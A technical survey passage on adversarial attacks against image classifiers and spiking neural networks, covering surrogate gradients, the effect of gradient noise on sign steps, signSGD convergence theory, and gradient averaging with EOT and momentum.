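In the example, suppose this gradient is positive for the pixel at 100. Steps of two levels have no effect until the pixel passes 104, when its rounded value jumps from 96 to 112. The approximate gradient keeps moving the pixel until then, whereas the exact one would have left it at 100. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more iterations because the individual steps are slightly wrong. They also found that using the smooth replacement in both passes was far less effective, and sometimes useless. They reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a defence by Guo and colleagues, which processes images before classifying them, to 0%.

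The error in such a gradient may partly cancel as the attack moves from image to image, but nothing guarantees that.

### Spiking networks and their surrogate gradients

The problem affects every neuron in a spiking neural network. These networks imitate how biological neurons communicate, and they can run on very little power. Each neuron adds its input over several time steps to a running total called the membrane potential, some of which leaks away at each step. If the potential exceeds a threshold, the neuron sends a 1, called a spike, and resets. Otherwise it sends a 0.

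A spiking neuron outputs H(u), where u is its membrane potential minus its threshold and H is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0. The derivative of H is zero everywhere else, so backpropagating through even one layer of spiking neurons gives a zero gradient. As in BPDA, researchers therefore replace the derivative with a surrogate gradient, a smooth bump centred on the threshold, while the forward pass still produces ordinary spikes.

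The attacker has to choose the surrogate. Lun, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker may not be able to tell which surrogate was used to train a model released only for use, since the surrogate does not affect the model's outputs.

The choice of surrogate makes a large difference. In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) ran Auto-PGD with seven surrogates against several spiking networks. For four of those surrogates, the table shows the share of initially correctly classified CIFAR-10 images that were still classified correctly under attack at a radius of 0.031.

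| Surrogate | VGG-16, trained as a spiking network | VGG-16, converted from an ordinary network | SEW ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 4.6% | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Sigmoid | 19.4% | 65.4% | 29.0% |
| Fast sigmoid | 74.1% | 15.3% | 16.2% |
| Piecewise exponential | 67.5% | 87.9% | 57.7% |

Someone who tested the first network with the fast sigmoid would have concluded that it was highly robust. On the converted network, the fast sigmoid is much better than the sigmoid, so a surrogate's performance on one network may not predict its performance on another. The arctangent did well on all three, but the piecewise exponential was strongest on ImageNet. Adversarial training narrows the differences but doesn't remove them. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the attack success rate was 73.2% with the best surrogate and 54.6% with the worst. Xu and colleagues did not match the surrogates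 for width. For example, their arctangent peaks at 1 and their sigmoid at 0.25, so the results mix the effects of a surrogate's shape and its sharpness.

Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, shuffled the order of each neuron's spikes and found that accuracy hardly changed, falling from 93.03% to about 92.5% on one network. Because spike timing seemed to matter so little, they took the gradient through each neuron's average firing rate instead of differentiating individual spikes. A single sign step using this gradient succeeded on 94.4% of images, compared with 89.9% using an ordinary surrogate gradient.

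That advantage did not hold in longer attacks on adversarially trained networks. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 100 iterations of Auto-PGD on one such CIFAR-10 network. The firing-rate method succeeded on 63.94% of images and the ordinary surrogate on 75.38%. Wang and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons, which used ten-iteration PGD, favored methods that merely raise the loss quickly at the start.

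### How sharp should the surrogate be?

The arctangent surrogate has the formula

g(u) = α / (2[1 + (παu/2)²]),

where α is its sharpness. The area under the curve is always 1, so a larger α makes the bump taller and narrower. At the threshold, g is 1 for α = 2 and 10 for α = 20. At a distance of 0.5 from the threshold, it is about 0.29 for α = 2 but only 0.04 for α = 20. A sharp surrogate thus passes almost no gradient through neurons far from the threshold. A flat one does, but it gives substantial weight to neurons that a small change to the image would not cause to fire or fall silent.

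Wang and colleagues describe a sharper surrogate as more accurate because its running integral is closer to the step function. Accuracy in this sense does not necessarily help an attacker, since the exact derivative is the limit of infinite sharpness and is useless for an attack. The best surrogate predicts the effect of a step of realistic length, and that effect depends on how far the neurons are from their thresholds.

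Their method, the Adaptive Sharpness Surrogate Gradient (ASSG), sets the sharpness from that distance. For a neuron at distance x from its threshold, they define the vanishing degree G(x) as the area under g between −x and x. It is 0 at the threshold and rises towards 1 far away, and it rises faster if the surrogate is sharp. For the exact derivative of the step function, G is 1 at every positive distance. For the arctangent surrogate, integration gives

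G(x) = (2/π) arctan(παx/2).

The aim is to keep the average of G below a chosen bound A as the attack changes the image and the neuron's distance varies. The slope of G is 2g(x), which never increases as x grows, so G is concave: its curve bends downwards. For a concave function, the average of the values is at most the value at the average, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. If μ is the neuron's mean distance from its threshold, the average of G is therefore at most G(μ), and it is enough to require

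(2/π) arctan(παμ/2) ≤ A, which means α ≤ (2/(πμ)) tan(πA/2).

ASSG uses the largest sharpness α that this allows, which is about 3.07/μ for A = 0.87. A neuron with a mean distance μ of 0.5 gets a sharpness of about 6.1, and one with a mean distance of 0.1 gets about 31. In both cases, the surrogate at the mean distance is about 4% of its peak height.

The attacker doesn't know μ in advance, so ASSG estimates it along the way, separately for every neuron and time step. After each iteration it updates two running averages:

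M ← 0.9M + 0.1|u|

D ← 0.9D + 0.1 | |u| − M |

M tracks the distance from the threshold, and D tracks how much that distance varies. The sharpness formula uses M + 1.5D in place of μ, which makes the surrogate somewhat flatter as a safety margin.

M starts at 1 and D at 0, so with A = 0.87 every neuron begins with a sharpness of 3.07. If a neuron stays at a distance of 0.2, its sharpness rises toward 15.4 but is only about 5.2 after 20 iterations. This slow increase may help explain why, in Wang and colleagues' experiments, two other methods had a higher loss than ASSG early in the attack but a lower one later.

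To test whether adaptation helps, Wang and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks with fixed arctangent surrogates over a range of sharpness values. The success rate first rose with sharpness and then fell, as expected from the trade-off. ASSG beat the best fixed value. The comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from giving each neuron its own sharpness or from updating it during the attack.

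The next table compares Auto-PGD's success rates on adversarially trained networks when it uses ASSG and when it uses the surrogate from the network's own training. CIFAR10-DVS is a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of whole frames.

| Test | Training surrogate | ASSG |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.38% | 84.06% |
| CIFAR-10, parallel spiking neurons | 78.49% | 97.25% |
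| CIFAR-100 | 88.22% | 91.60% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 36.10% | 47.00% |

Changing only the backward pass exposed many adversarial examples that the first attack had missed. The rates rose further, to 88.44% on the first network, when Wang and colleagues also replaced Auto-PGD with their own update rule, SA-PGD. ASSG moderately increases time and memory use. With it, 100 steps on a batch of 256 images took 15.4 seconds instead of 11.3 and used about 43% more memory.

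The theory bounds the vanishing degree of each neuron separately, although the gradient has to pass through many neurons in a row. It also gives no value for A. Wang and colleagues searched between 0.82 and 0.90 and reported the best result for each setting, though they found that performance was not very sensitive to the choice. They leave it to future work to explain why a larger safety margin helped. On the first CIFAR-10 network, the SA-PGD success rate rose from 86.33% with no D term to 88.44% with the standard weight of 1.5, and to 89.30% with a weight of 3.5, even though they retuned A each time.

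The dependence on surrogates makes some defences hard to judge. *MPD-SGR* (2025) trains spiking networks so that fewer membrane potentials fall in the region where the surrogate is active. This could make the network itself more robust, because a neuron far from its threshold is harder to flip, but it also shrinks the gradient that a standard attack needs. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) also finds that sparse input gradients tend to hinder attacks. An attack whose surrogate widens as the potentials move away from the threshold would help separate the two effects.

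### Gradients that are random

Some defences introduce randomness on purpose. A defence by Dhillon and colleagues switches off a random subset of the network's activations each time it runs, so two evaluations of the same image give different gradients. Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a radius of 0.031, which suggests that the randomness had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

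An attacker who can see only the network's outputs has to estimate the gradient, which introduces another source of error. A finite-difference estimate changes one pixel value by a small amount h in each direction and divides the difference in loss by 2h. For a CIFAR-10 image, this takes 6,144 evaluations per gradient. If the network is deterministic, the error comes mainly from the curvature of the loss and is the same every time. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposes adding randomness to the outputs, and dividing by 2h magnifies the resulting error. If each loss value has random error with a standard deviation of 0.001 and h is 0.01, each entry of the estimated gradient has an error of about 0.07, seven times the size of a typical entry of 0.01.

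Randomness can also come from how a network encodes its input. Many spiking networks receive pixel values directly, but others use a Poisson encoder, which makes each pixel spike at random at every time step, with a probability equal to its brightness. Over four time steps, the observed firing rate of a pixel with brightness 0.6 has a standard deviation of about 0.24. An attack with a radius of 8/255 can change the brightness by only about 0.03, roughly an eighth of that standard deviation.

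The encoder also has no ordinary derivative. Because its average output equals the brightness, Bu and colleagues set the derivative to 1, as in BPDA. The resulting gradient can therefore be both biased and random. ASSG no longer leads with a Poisson encoder. On CIFAR-10 under Auto-PGD, its success rate was 60.70%, compared with 61.88% for an earlier method called HART.

In Bu and colleagues' experiments, a random encoder greatly weakened an iterative attack. With direct input, on a network without adversarial training, FGSM succeeded on 85.3% of images and five-step PGD on 99.4%. With a Poisson encoder on the same architecture, the rates fell to 55.0% for FGSM and 51.9% for PGD. Each PGD step was two levels long and the radius was eight, so a pixel that started at its original value would end two levels short of the edge if one of the five steps had the wrong sign.

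## What does gradient noise do to a sign step?

When random error in the gradient changes a sign step, it usually reverses a sign, which moves the pixel a full step in the wrong direction. These reversals lower the expected gain of each step and repeatedly move pixels away from the edge of the L-infinity ball. Shorter steps reduce both effects as long as each sign is right more often than wrong. If a sign is usually wrong, shorter steps make the attack more likely to fail on that pixel.

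### The expected gain of one noisy step

The success probability ρᵢ is the chance that ĝᵢ, the attacker's noisy estimate of the gradient entry gᵢ, has the right sign. If the estimate is never exactly zero, the sign-flip probability is 1 − ρᵢ. *Stochastic Sign Descent Methods* (Safaryan and Richtárik, 2019) uses success probabilities to prove that sign steps can train a network despite noisy gradients. Its main argument also works for an attack that tries to increase the loss, if the attack doesn't clip.

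The argument assumes that the loss is smooth. Each pixel has a curvature bound Cᵢ, and changing the image by s gives

L(x + s) ≥ L(x) + Σ gᵢsᵢ − ½ Σ Cᵢsᵢ².

The first sum is the linear estimate of the gain, and the second is the most that curvature can take away from it.

In a sign step, every sᵢ is +η or −η, so sᵢ² is η² whether the sign is right or wrong. Noise therefore leaves the curvature term alone and changes only the linear part. Pixel i adds η|gᵢ| with probability ρᵢ and subtracts η|gᵢ| otherwise, which averages out at η(2ρᵢ − 1)|gᵢ|. Summing over the pixels gives

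expected gain ≥ ηG − (η²/2)C, where G = Σ(2ρᵢ − 1)|gᵢ| and C = ΣCᵢ.

G is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries, each weighted by how reliable its sign is. The weight is 1 for a sign that is always right, 0 for one that is right half the time, and negative for one that is usually wrong.

The bound is positive for step sizes below 2G/C and highest at G/C. Noise lowers G but not C, so it narrows the range of useful step sizes. The table shows this for the earlier two-pixel gradient of (3, −1), with a curvature bound of 100 for each pixel.

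| | Exact signs | Each sign right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient G | 4 | 1.6 |
| Step size at which the guarantee ends | 10.2 levels | 4.1 levels |
| Best step size | 5.1 levels | 2.0 levels |
| Guaranteed expected gain at the best step size | 0.040 | 0.0064 |

The useful range shrinks to 40% of its former width, and the best guaranteed gain falls to 16%, the square of 40%.

If the step size is fixed instead, the guarantee holds only while G is above ηC/2. For one pixel near a rounded peak, where the gradient is C times the distance d to the peak, exact signs keep the guarantee until d = η/2, the same half step that limited the oscillating attack earlier. If the sign is right 70% of the time, the guarantee holds only until d = 1.25η, and closer to the peak the next step lowers the loss on average. On other losses the bound may be pessimistic, since the actual curvature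 can be smaller than Cᵢ.

### How often signs flip

The probability that noise flips the sign of a gradient entry depends on the entry's size relative to the standard deviation of its noise. If the noise is Gaussian, this probability is easy to calculate. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gives an upper bound that holds for any symmetric noise distribution with a single peak.

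| Gradient entry divided by noise | Flip probability, bell curve | Upper limit, any single-peaked symmetric noise | Weight 2ρ − 1, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.997 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 21.1% | 0.683 |
| 1/2 | 30.9% | 35.6% | 0.383 |
| 1/7 | 44.3% | 45.9% | 0.114 |

The last row matches the earlier finite-difference example, where the error was about seven times a typical gradient entry. With gradients this noisy, each step keeps about 11% of the linear gain.

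When all pixels have equally strong noise, signs flip mostly at pixels with small gradients, where a wrong sign reduces G only slightly. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both pixels of the example, the entry of 3 almost never flips and the entry of −1 flips 16% of the time, so G drops only from 4 to about 3.7.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) shows how much the large gradient entries matter. It ran FGSM on three networks, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 random images from each dataset. The attack used the correct sign for the 30% of pixels with the largest gradients and a coin flip for each of the others. It fooled the networks on about 70% of the images they had originally classified correctly. Only about 65% of all the signs were right, including the lucky guesses, but the pixels with reliable signs accounted for much of the gradient.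 If gradient entries followed a bell curve, the largest 30% would account for about 58% of the total absolute gradient.

These were single steps, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an attack draws new errors at every iteration.

### Why clipped pixels drift back from the edge

The bound on the expected gain fails once pixels reach the edge of the ball. If a pixel is already at its best allowed value, a step with the right sign would push it outside the ball, so clipping cancels the move. A step with the wrong sign moves it inwards by η. The pixel can therefore only reduce the gain, and its expected contribution is −(1 − ρᵢ)η|gᵢ|.

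A model of a single pixel illustrates the effect of noise. Its figures are an original calculation, not a published result. The pixel's true gradient is constant and positive, so the attack does best by raising the pixel ε above its original value. Each estimated sign is independently wrong 30% of the time, which corresponds to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation about 1.9 times the gradient. The pixel's change from its original value follows a random walk between −ε and +ε, with an upward drift.

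In the long run, the pixel moves up from any position as often as it moves back down to it. Since it goes up 70% of the time and down 30% of the time, it spends 3/7 as much time at each position as at the position above it. If there are many positions, it is 0.75 steps below the edge on average. For any sign-flip probability q below one half, the average distance is about q/(1 − 2q) steps.

| Step size | Average position after 10 steps | Long-run average position | Average number of steps to reach the edge |
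|---|---|---|---|
| 2ε | 0.40ε | 0.40ε | 1.4 |
| ε/4 | 0.67ε | 0.81ε | 10 |
| ε/16 | 0.25ε | 0.95ε | 40 |

All three walks start at the original pixel value. A step of 2ε moves the pixel from one end of its range to the other whenever the sign changes. A step of ε/16 eventually gets closest to the edge, but after ten iterations it has covered only a quarter of the distance and is well behind a step of ε/4. The best fixed step size therefore depends on the number of iterations as well as on the noise.

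The loss in this model is linear, so the shortfall comes entirely from clipping. On a curved loss, any overshooting of a rounded peak would add to the shortfall.

Keeping the best image from a long run hardly helps when there are many pixels. Suppose the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image have equal absolute gradients and independent gradient errors. With a step of ε/4, the attack reaches about 81% of the attainable linear gain, and this share typically varies by only about half a percentage point between iterations. Each value is at its optimum more than half the time, but the chance that all 3,072 are at their optima at once is negligible.

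The model may also help explain why five-step PGD did no better than FGSM in the Poisson-encoder experiment of Bu and colleagues. If each sign has a 30% chance of being flipped, one step of ε moves an average of 0.40ε in the correct direction, and five steps of ε/4 move an average of 0.46ε. On a nearly linear loss, five steps would be only slightly better than one. The model does not explain why PGD did slightly worse, and nobody has measured the flip rate in that experiment.

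### When the sign is wrong more often than right

An unbiased gradient estimate can have the wrong sign most of the time. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example with a single variable confined to the interval from −1 to 1, much as a pixel is confined in an attack. Restated as a maximization problem, their example has the loss x/4, which is largest at x = 1. The gradient estimate is 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. Its average is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, the true gradient, but its sign is wrong 75% of the time.

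Away from the edges, a step of size η along the raw estimate raises the loss by η/16 on average. A sign step lowers it by η/8 on average, because the rare large value affects the step no more than the common small one does.

In the random-walk model, when the sign is wrong 75% of the time, the pixel's average position is −0.50ε with a step of 2ε, −0.88ε with ε/4 and −0.97ε with ε/16. Here, smaller steps keep the pixel closer to the wrong limit. Karimireddy and colleagues leave open the possibility that tuning the step size might fix this example, but no step size chosen in advance can, because the average sign points the wrong way regardless of step size. Averaging enough gradients before taking the sign would work.

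Another repair, used in *SignSVRG* (2023), is to add uniform random noise to each gradient estimate before taking its sign. If that noise ranges from −4 to +4 in the example, an estimate of 4 always keeps its positive sign, and an estimate of −1 becomes positive 3/8 of the time. Overall the sign is positive with probability 1/4 + (3/4)(3/8), or about 53%, so the pixel now drifts in the right direction. But the drift is weak, and with a step of ε/16 the pixel would average only about 0.56ε in the long run.

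This kind of lopsided noise could arise in a defence that switches off activations at random. If an activation with a large effect on the loss stays on in only a quarter of the runs, its contribution to the gradient is large in those runs and missing from the others. Whether this makes many gradient signs wrong in most runs of a real defence is an open question.

Karimireddy and colleagues also built an example in which no sequence of step sizes helps, even though the loss is smooth. Their nonsmooth example, described earlier, traps sign steps even with exact gradients, while this one depends on random ones. One version of the task is to minimise

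f(x₁, x₂) = (1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂)² + (−0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂)²,

whose lowest point is (0, 0). At each step, the program picks one of the two squares at random and computes only its gradient.

At (1, 1), the gradient is (3, −1) if the program picks the first square and (−1, 3) if it picks the second. The average is (1, 1), so on average an ordinary gradient step would lower both variables and move towards the minimum. But every nonzero sampled gradient has one positive and one negative entry, so a sign step leaves x₁ + x₂ unchanged, as in the nonsmooth example, and f never falls below its starting value of 2.

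Safaryan and Richtárik trace the failure to how often each sign is right. In a cone-shaped region around the line x₁ = x₂, each sign is right at most half the time. The weighted gradient G is then zero or negative, so the one-step bound does not guarantee a gain at any step size. Outside the region the signs are correct, but following them leads back into it.

Karimireddy and colleagues extend the trap to any number of variables, if every sampled gradient has the same pattern of signs or its exact opposite. That allows two of the four possible patterns with two variables, but only two of 2^3,072 with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so an attack is very unlikely to meet the condition exactly. Milder versions, in which only some groups of pixels flip sign together, are more plausible.

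### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Most of the theory concerns signSGD, which trains a network by taking sign steps on its weights. Its gradients are noisy because each one comes from a random batch of training examples. The theorems show that the gradient shrinks as training goes on, and they differ mainly in their assumptions about the noise.

In *signSGD*, Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) assume that the gradient is unbiased and that each entry's noise has a standard deviation of at most σᵢ, but they assume nothing about the shape of the noise distribution. They also assume curvature bounds and a limit on how far the loss can improve, as the other theorems do. Noise can flip an entry's sign only if the error is at least as large as |gᵢ|, and they use this to show that the probability of a flip is at most σᵢ/|gᵢ|. Each flip lowers the weighted gradient by 2|gᵢ|, so noise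 lowers it by at most 2σᵢ per entry on average.

Once the total absolute gradient has fallen to 2Σσᵢ, this argument no longer guarantees progress at any step size. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues avoid this limit by averaging K gradients at each of K steps, with a fixed step size of 1/√(CK). The total absolute gradient, averaged over the run, then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. A 100-step attack using this method would need 10,000 gradients per image. *StoSignSGD* (2026) also describes signSGD as relying heavily on large batches.

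Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues remove the need for large batches by assuming that the noise is single-peaked and symmetric. The sign-flip probability then never exceeds one half, and one gradient per step is enough for a convergence rate of 1/√K. However, this rate uses a weaker measure of progress, in which entries with strong noise count as gᵢ²/σᵢ instead of |gᵢ|, so a small, noisy entry counts for very little. In their CIFAR-10 training run, all entries were in this noisy range by about the fortieth pass through the data.

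Safaryan and Richtárik need neither symmetry nor unbiased gradients. They require only that every nonzero entry has a success probability above one half. If R is the most that the loss can still improve, adding up the one-step bound over K steps gives

average of G ≤ R/(ηK) + ηC/2.

The first term shrinks as the run gets longer, but the second stays constant, at the threshold where a fixed step loses its guarantee. If the step size decreases in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the step number, the smallest expected G so far falls towards zero roughly as (log K)/√K.

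A small G can mean either that the gradient is small or that the signs are almost useless. Safaryan and Richtárik acknowledge that their rates can therefore be arbitrarily slow. Even with good signs, the guarantee is modest over the length of a typical attack. In the two-pixel example with C = 200, suppose that the loss can rise by at most 1. For 100 steps, the best fixed step size is about 2.6 levels, which guarantees only that G averages at most 2. With exact signs, that is half of G's starting value.

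Their experiments fit the theory. They minimised the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, in ten variables. With a fixed step of 0.25, the method diverged when noise pushed the success probabilities well below one half, oscillated when they were close to one half, and improved as they approached 1. At a fixed noise level, the method settled near the solution with steps of 0.1 and 0.05, and converged more slowly with a step of 0.01.

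Safaryan and Richtárik have since posted a correction to one theorem, which covers a separate method for training on several machines. The theorem originally allowed each machine to have its own objective, but the proof worked only if all the machines shared the same one. The correction doesn't affect the single-machine results, which are the ones relevant to attacks.

Tao, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove in *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD* that signSGD with a fixed step size cannot improve on the known upper bounds in the worst case. When noise dominates, halving the target for the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries takes about 16 times as many gradient evaluations.

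In their worst case, the gradient estimate is usually exactly zero, and otherwise it is large and has the right sign. For a true entry of 0.01 and a noise level of 0.07, the estimate is zero 49 times out of 50 and 0.5 the other time. If the sign of zero is defined as zero, the pixel moves once in 50 steps on average, always in the right direction. Noise can therefore stall an attack without reversing any signs.

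### Noise with heavy tails

So far, all the theorems with a noise limit σᵢ assume a finite variance. Heavy-tailed noise produces extreme values so often that its variance may be infinite. One extreme error can make a raw gradient step move a pixel across its whole range, but a sign step moves the pixel by η whether the error is 1 or 1,000.

Kornilov, Zmushko and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a guarantee in *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise*. They assume that the loss is smooth, the gradients are unbiased, and the average of |error|^κ is finite for some κ between 1 and 2. Finite variance is the case κ = 2, and smaller values allow heavier tails. Their result holds with high probability for a single run, whereas most earlier results hold only on average over many runs.

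Without averaging, their bound on the total absolute gradient never falls below 4Σσᵢ, where σᵢ now measures the heavy-tailed noise. They use larger batches to reach a target a, and the number of gradient evaluations grows as a to the power −(3κ − 2)/(κ − 1), apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the target multiplies that number by 16 when κ = 2, by 32 when κ = 1.5 and by 256 when κ = 1.2. The sign step therefore still works with heavy-tailed noise, but high accuracy can require far more gradient evaluations. If the noise is also single-peaked and symmetric, taking a majority vote among the signs of several gradients brings the factor back to 16 for every κ.

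*Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same dependence on the tails for signSGD with momentum, while allowing the noise to grow with the gradient. Yu, Tao and colleagues point out that heavy tails are common in training language models and that gradient noise in computer vision is typically more concentrated. Both observations are about weight gradients, so they do not establish whether the input gradients in an attack have heavy tails.

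Sign steps also have an advantage when noise hits only a few pixels. Tao, Yu and Zhang show that when only one of d variables is noisy, ordinary gradient steps can need d times as many evaluations as sign steps. In an attack, a few extremely noisy pixels therefore cannot dominate a sign update.

### Which assumptions does an attack meet?

An attack meets the requirement that the loss has an upper limit, because a continuous loss is bounded inside the box, even though cross-entropy is unbounded in general. Whether the loss is smooth depends on the network. Smooth activation functions give finite curvature bounds, but no such bound holds at the creases of a ReLU network. *Stochastic Subgradient Methods with Guaranteed Global Stability in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2023) describes the convergence of signSGD on nonsmooth networks as largely unexplored.

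If a defence draws new random values at each run and the attacker can differentiate through them, one run usually gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss. A surrogate gradient is biased, so theorems that require an unbiased estimate do not apply to it. Safaryan and Richtárik allow bias, but a deterministic surrogate always gives the same signs for a given image. The probability that a pixel's sign is correct is therefore either 1 or 0, and a single wrong sign violates their condition.

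The evidence that gradient noise is single-peaked and symmetric comes mostly from training networks. Two papers (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues; Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues) plotted the noise for image networks and found it close to symmetric, but they used batches of 128 or 256 images, and averaging over a batch brings noise closer to a bell curve. An attack that runs a random defence once per step has no such averaging, so its noise may be lopsided or have two peaks. Such noise doesn't necessarily make the attack fail. Safaryan and Richtárik trained a small network on batches that each contained only the digits 0 to 4 or only the digits 5 to 9. The gradient noise became skewed and had several peaks, but signSGD still converged.

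None of these signSGD theorems includes the projection. Their measure of success is whether the gradient approaches zero, but the gradient need not be zero when the best image lies on the edge of the ball. In the one-pixel model, for example, the gradient is constant and the best point is the edge. A suitable measure would ignore gradient entries that push a pixel against its limit. The attack must also change the network's prediction, and a point where the loss stops rising may not do that.

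A few results do cover limits of this kind. *SignSVRG* states that its proof for sign steps with added noise carries over to projected descent with small changes, although that result is not about signs taken directly from noisy gradients. *Lions and Muons* (2025) proves convergence under a norm constraint for Lion, a training method that takes the sign of a running average of gradients. Its analysis treats each update as a move partway towards a corner of the allowed set, rather than as a step followed by clipping.

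Lou, Sun and Nocedal (2024) study projection onto a box in *Design Guidelines for Noise-Tolerant Optimization with Applications in Robust Design*, but with ordinary gradients instead of their signs. They prove that when the noise is bounded, the method reaches only a neighbourhood of a stationary point. They also warn against comparing noisy losses directly, because random error can make a good step look bad. Their method accepts a step unless the measured loss worsens by more than a margin based on the noise level. The warning applies to a variant by Safaryan and Richtárik that keeps a step only if it improves the loss. An attacker can usually run the extra loss evaluation this variant needs, but on a randomised network the comparison may be wrong.

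## Can averaging gradients repair the noise?

Averaging can reduce random error in the gradient. An attacker can compute several gradients at the same image and average them, but this multiplies the computation needed for each step. Alternatively, the attacker can keep a running average of the gradients from successive steps. This adds almost no computation, but the older gradients were computed at earlier versions of the image.

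### Several gradients at one image

Suppose a defence draws new random values r each time it runs, so the loss L(x, y; r) varies between runs. Athalye and colleagues attack the average loss. Its gradient equals the average of the individual gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by running the network m times with fresh random values:

ĝ = (1/m)[∇L(x, y; r₁) + … + ∇L(x, y; rₘ)].

The attack then takes an ordinary sign step, η·sign(ĝ), and clips. This method is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), after random transformations of the image such as rotations, but it works for any randomness that the attacker can sample, including the Poisson encoders of some spiking networks. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks, also records the name "averaged PGD", or APGD, for the same update, which is unrelated to Auto-PGD.

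If the errors are independent, averaging m gradients divides the standard deviation of the noise by √m. The table shows the effect on a pixel with Gaussian noise four times the size of its gradient.

| Gradients averaged | Chance of a wrong sign | Weight 2ρ − 1 | Best guaranteed gain, relative to one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.20 | 1 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 21% | 0.57 | 8.4 |
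| 40 | 6% | 0.89 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.99 | 25 |

The last column uses the earlier one-step bound, in which the best guaranteed gain is G²/(2C), and assumes that every pixel has the same ratio of noise to gradient. Averaging four gradients makes this gain nearly four times as large as with one, but averaging 40 makes it only 20 times as large. The best step size, G/C, also grows, and with ten gradients it is 2.9 times as long as with one. An attacker who averages gradients without lengthening the step therefore loses part of the benefit.

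Attackers rarely know the noise level in advance, but they can measure how often gradients computed at the same image agree in sign. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, measured this on a defence that applies random transformations to the image. The attacks with the least variable gradients were the strongest. Sitawarin and colleagues also reduced the variance by changing the loss. They averaged the logits over the random runs and used the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit as the loss, which worked better than averaging cross-entropy gradients.

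Randomness also makes it harder to check whether an attack has succeeded, because an image may fool the network in one run and not in the next. In tests of a random defence, *Stochastic Security* (2020) found that an attack came close to full strength with 15 to 20 gradients per step, but confirming a success took about 150 runs.

### Reusing gradients from earlier steps

The best-known attack with momentum is MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2018. It keeps a running total v, which starts at zero:

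v(t+1) = β·v(t) + g(t)/S(t)

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + η·sign(v(t+1)) ].

Dividing each gradient g(t) by S(t), the sum of its absolute entries, makes every gradient enter the total at the same overall size. The factor β sets how quickly old gradients fade. Since the attack uses only the sign of v, a running total and a running average give the same step.

Suppose the true gradient stays constant and the errors are independent and equally large. The variance of a weighted average is then the variance of one gradient times the sum of the squared weights. An exponential average gives the gradient from k steps ago a weight of (1 − β)βᵏ, and the squares of these weights add up to (1 − β)/(1 + β). It therefore reduces noise as much as a plain average of (1 + β)/(1 − β) independent gradients, which is 19 for β = 0.9 and three for β = 0.5. In the example above, the chance of a wrong sign falls from 40%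 to 14% with β = 0.9, and to 33% with β = 0.5.

The full benefit of averaging takes time to build up. After ten steps, an average with β = 0.9 reduces noise only about as much as an equal average of nine gradients. With β = 1, older gradients don't lose weight, so after 40 steps the total weights all 40 equally. Guesmi and Shafique (2025) ran MI-FGSM this way in *DRIFT*.

The gradients in the average have a mean age of nine steps for β = 0.9 and one step for β = 0.5. Eight steps of ε/4 can cross the whole L-infinity ball, so with β = 0.9 much of the average may come from gradients computed in a distant part of the ball. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues therefore describe momentum as a trade-off between bias and variance. Errors also last longer than under EOT because successive averages share most of their gradients, so a pixel with the wrong sign tends to keep it for several steps.

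Momentum can greatly strengthen EOT. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked their random-transformation defence on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a radius of 16/255. Standard EOT with ten samples per step left robust accuracy at about 70%. A new loss and a modified backward pass lowered it to 51%, and adding momentum lowered it further to 6%. With momentum but not the new loss, it was 23%. Their version of momentum combines several running totals of past gradients, each with a different decay factor, because the best single factor varied between settings. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the complete attack left 29.9% and the baseline 33.8%.

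### More samples or more steps?

With a fixed number of gradient evaluations, an attacker can either average several gradients at each point to get more accurate signs, or take more steps with a new gradient at each. Single gradients are slightly better under the one-step bound, because averaging ten takes ten times as many evaluations but gives only 8.4 times the guaranteed gain. However, the bound does not account for clipping, which shifts the comparison toward averaging.

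This section measures the effect of averaging in the earlier one-pixel model, now with noise four times the size of the gradient and a budget of 40 gradients. The figures are again an original calculation.

| Use of 40 gradients | Step size | Average final position |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps, one gradient each | ε/4 | 0.54ε |
| 4 steps, ten gradients each | ε/2 | 0.72ε |
| 1 step, 40 gradients | ε | 0.89ε |

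The loss in this model is linear, so its true gradient is the same at every point. The gradient of a curved loss changes as the attack moves, so the best split of gradient evaluations between averaging and taking more steps depends on the curvature as well as the noise.

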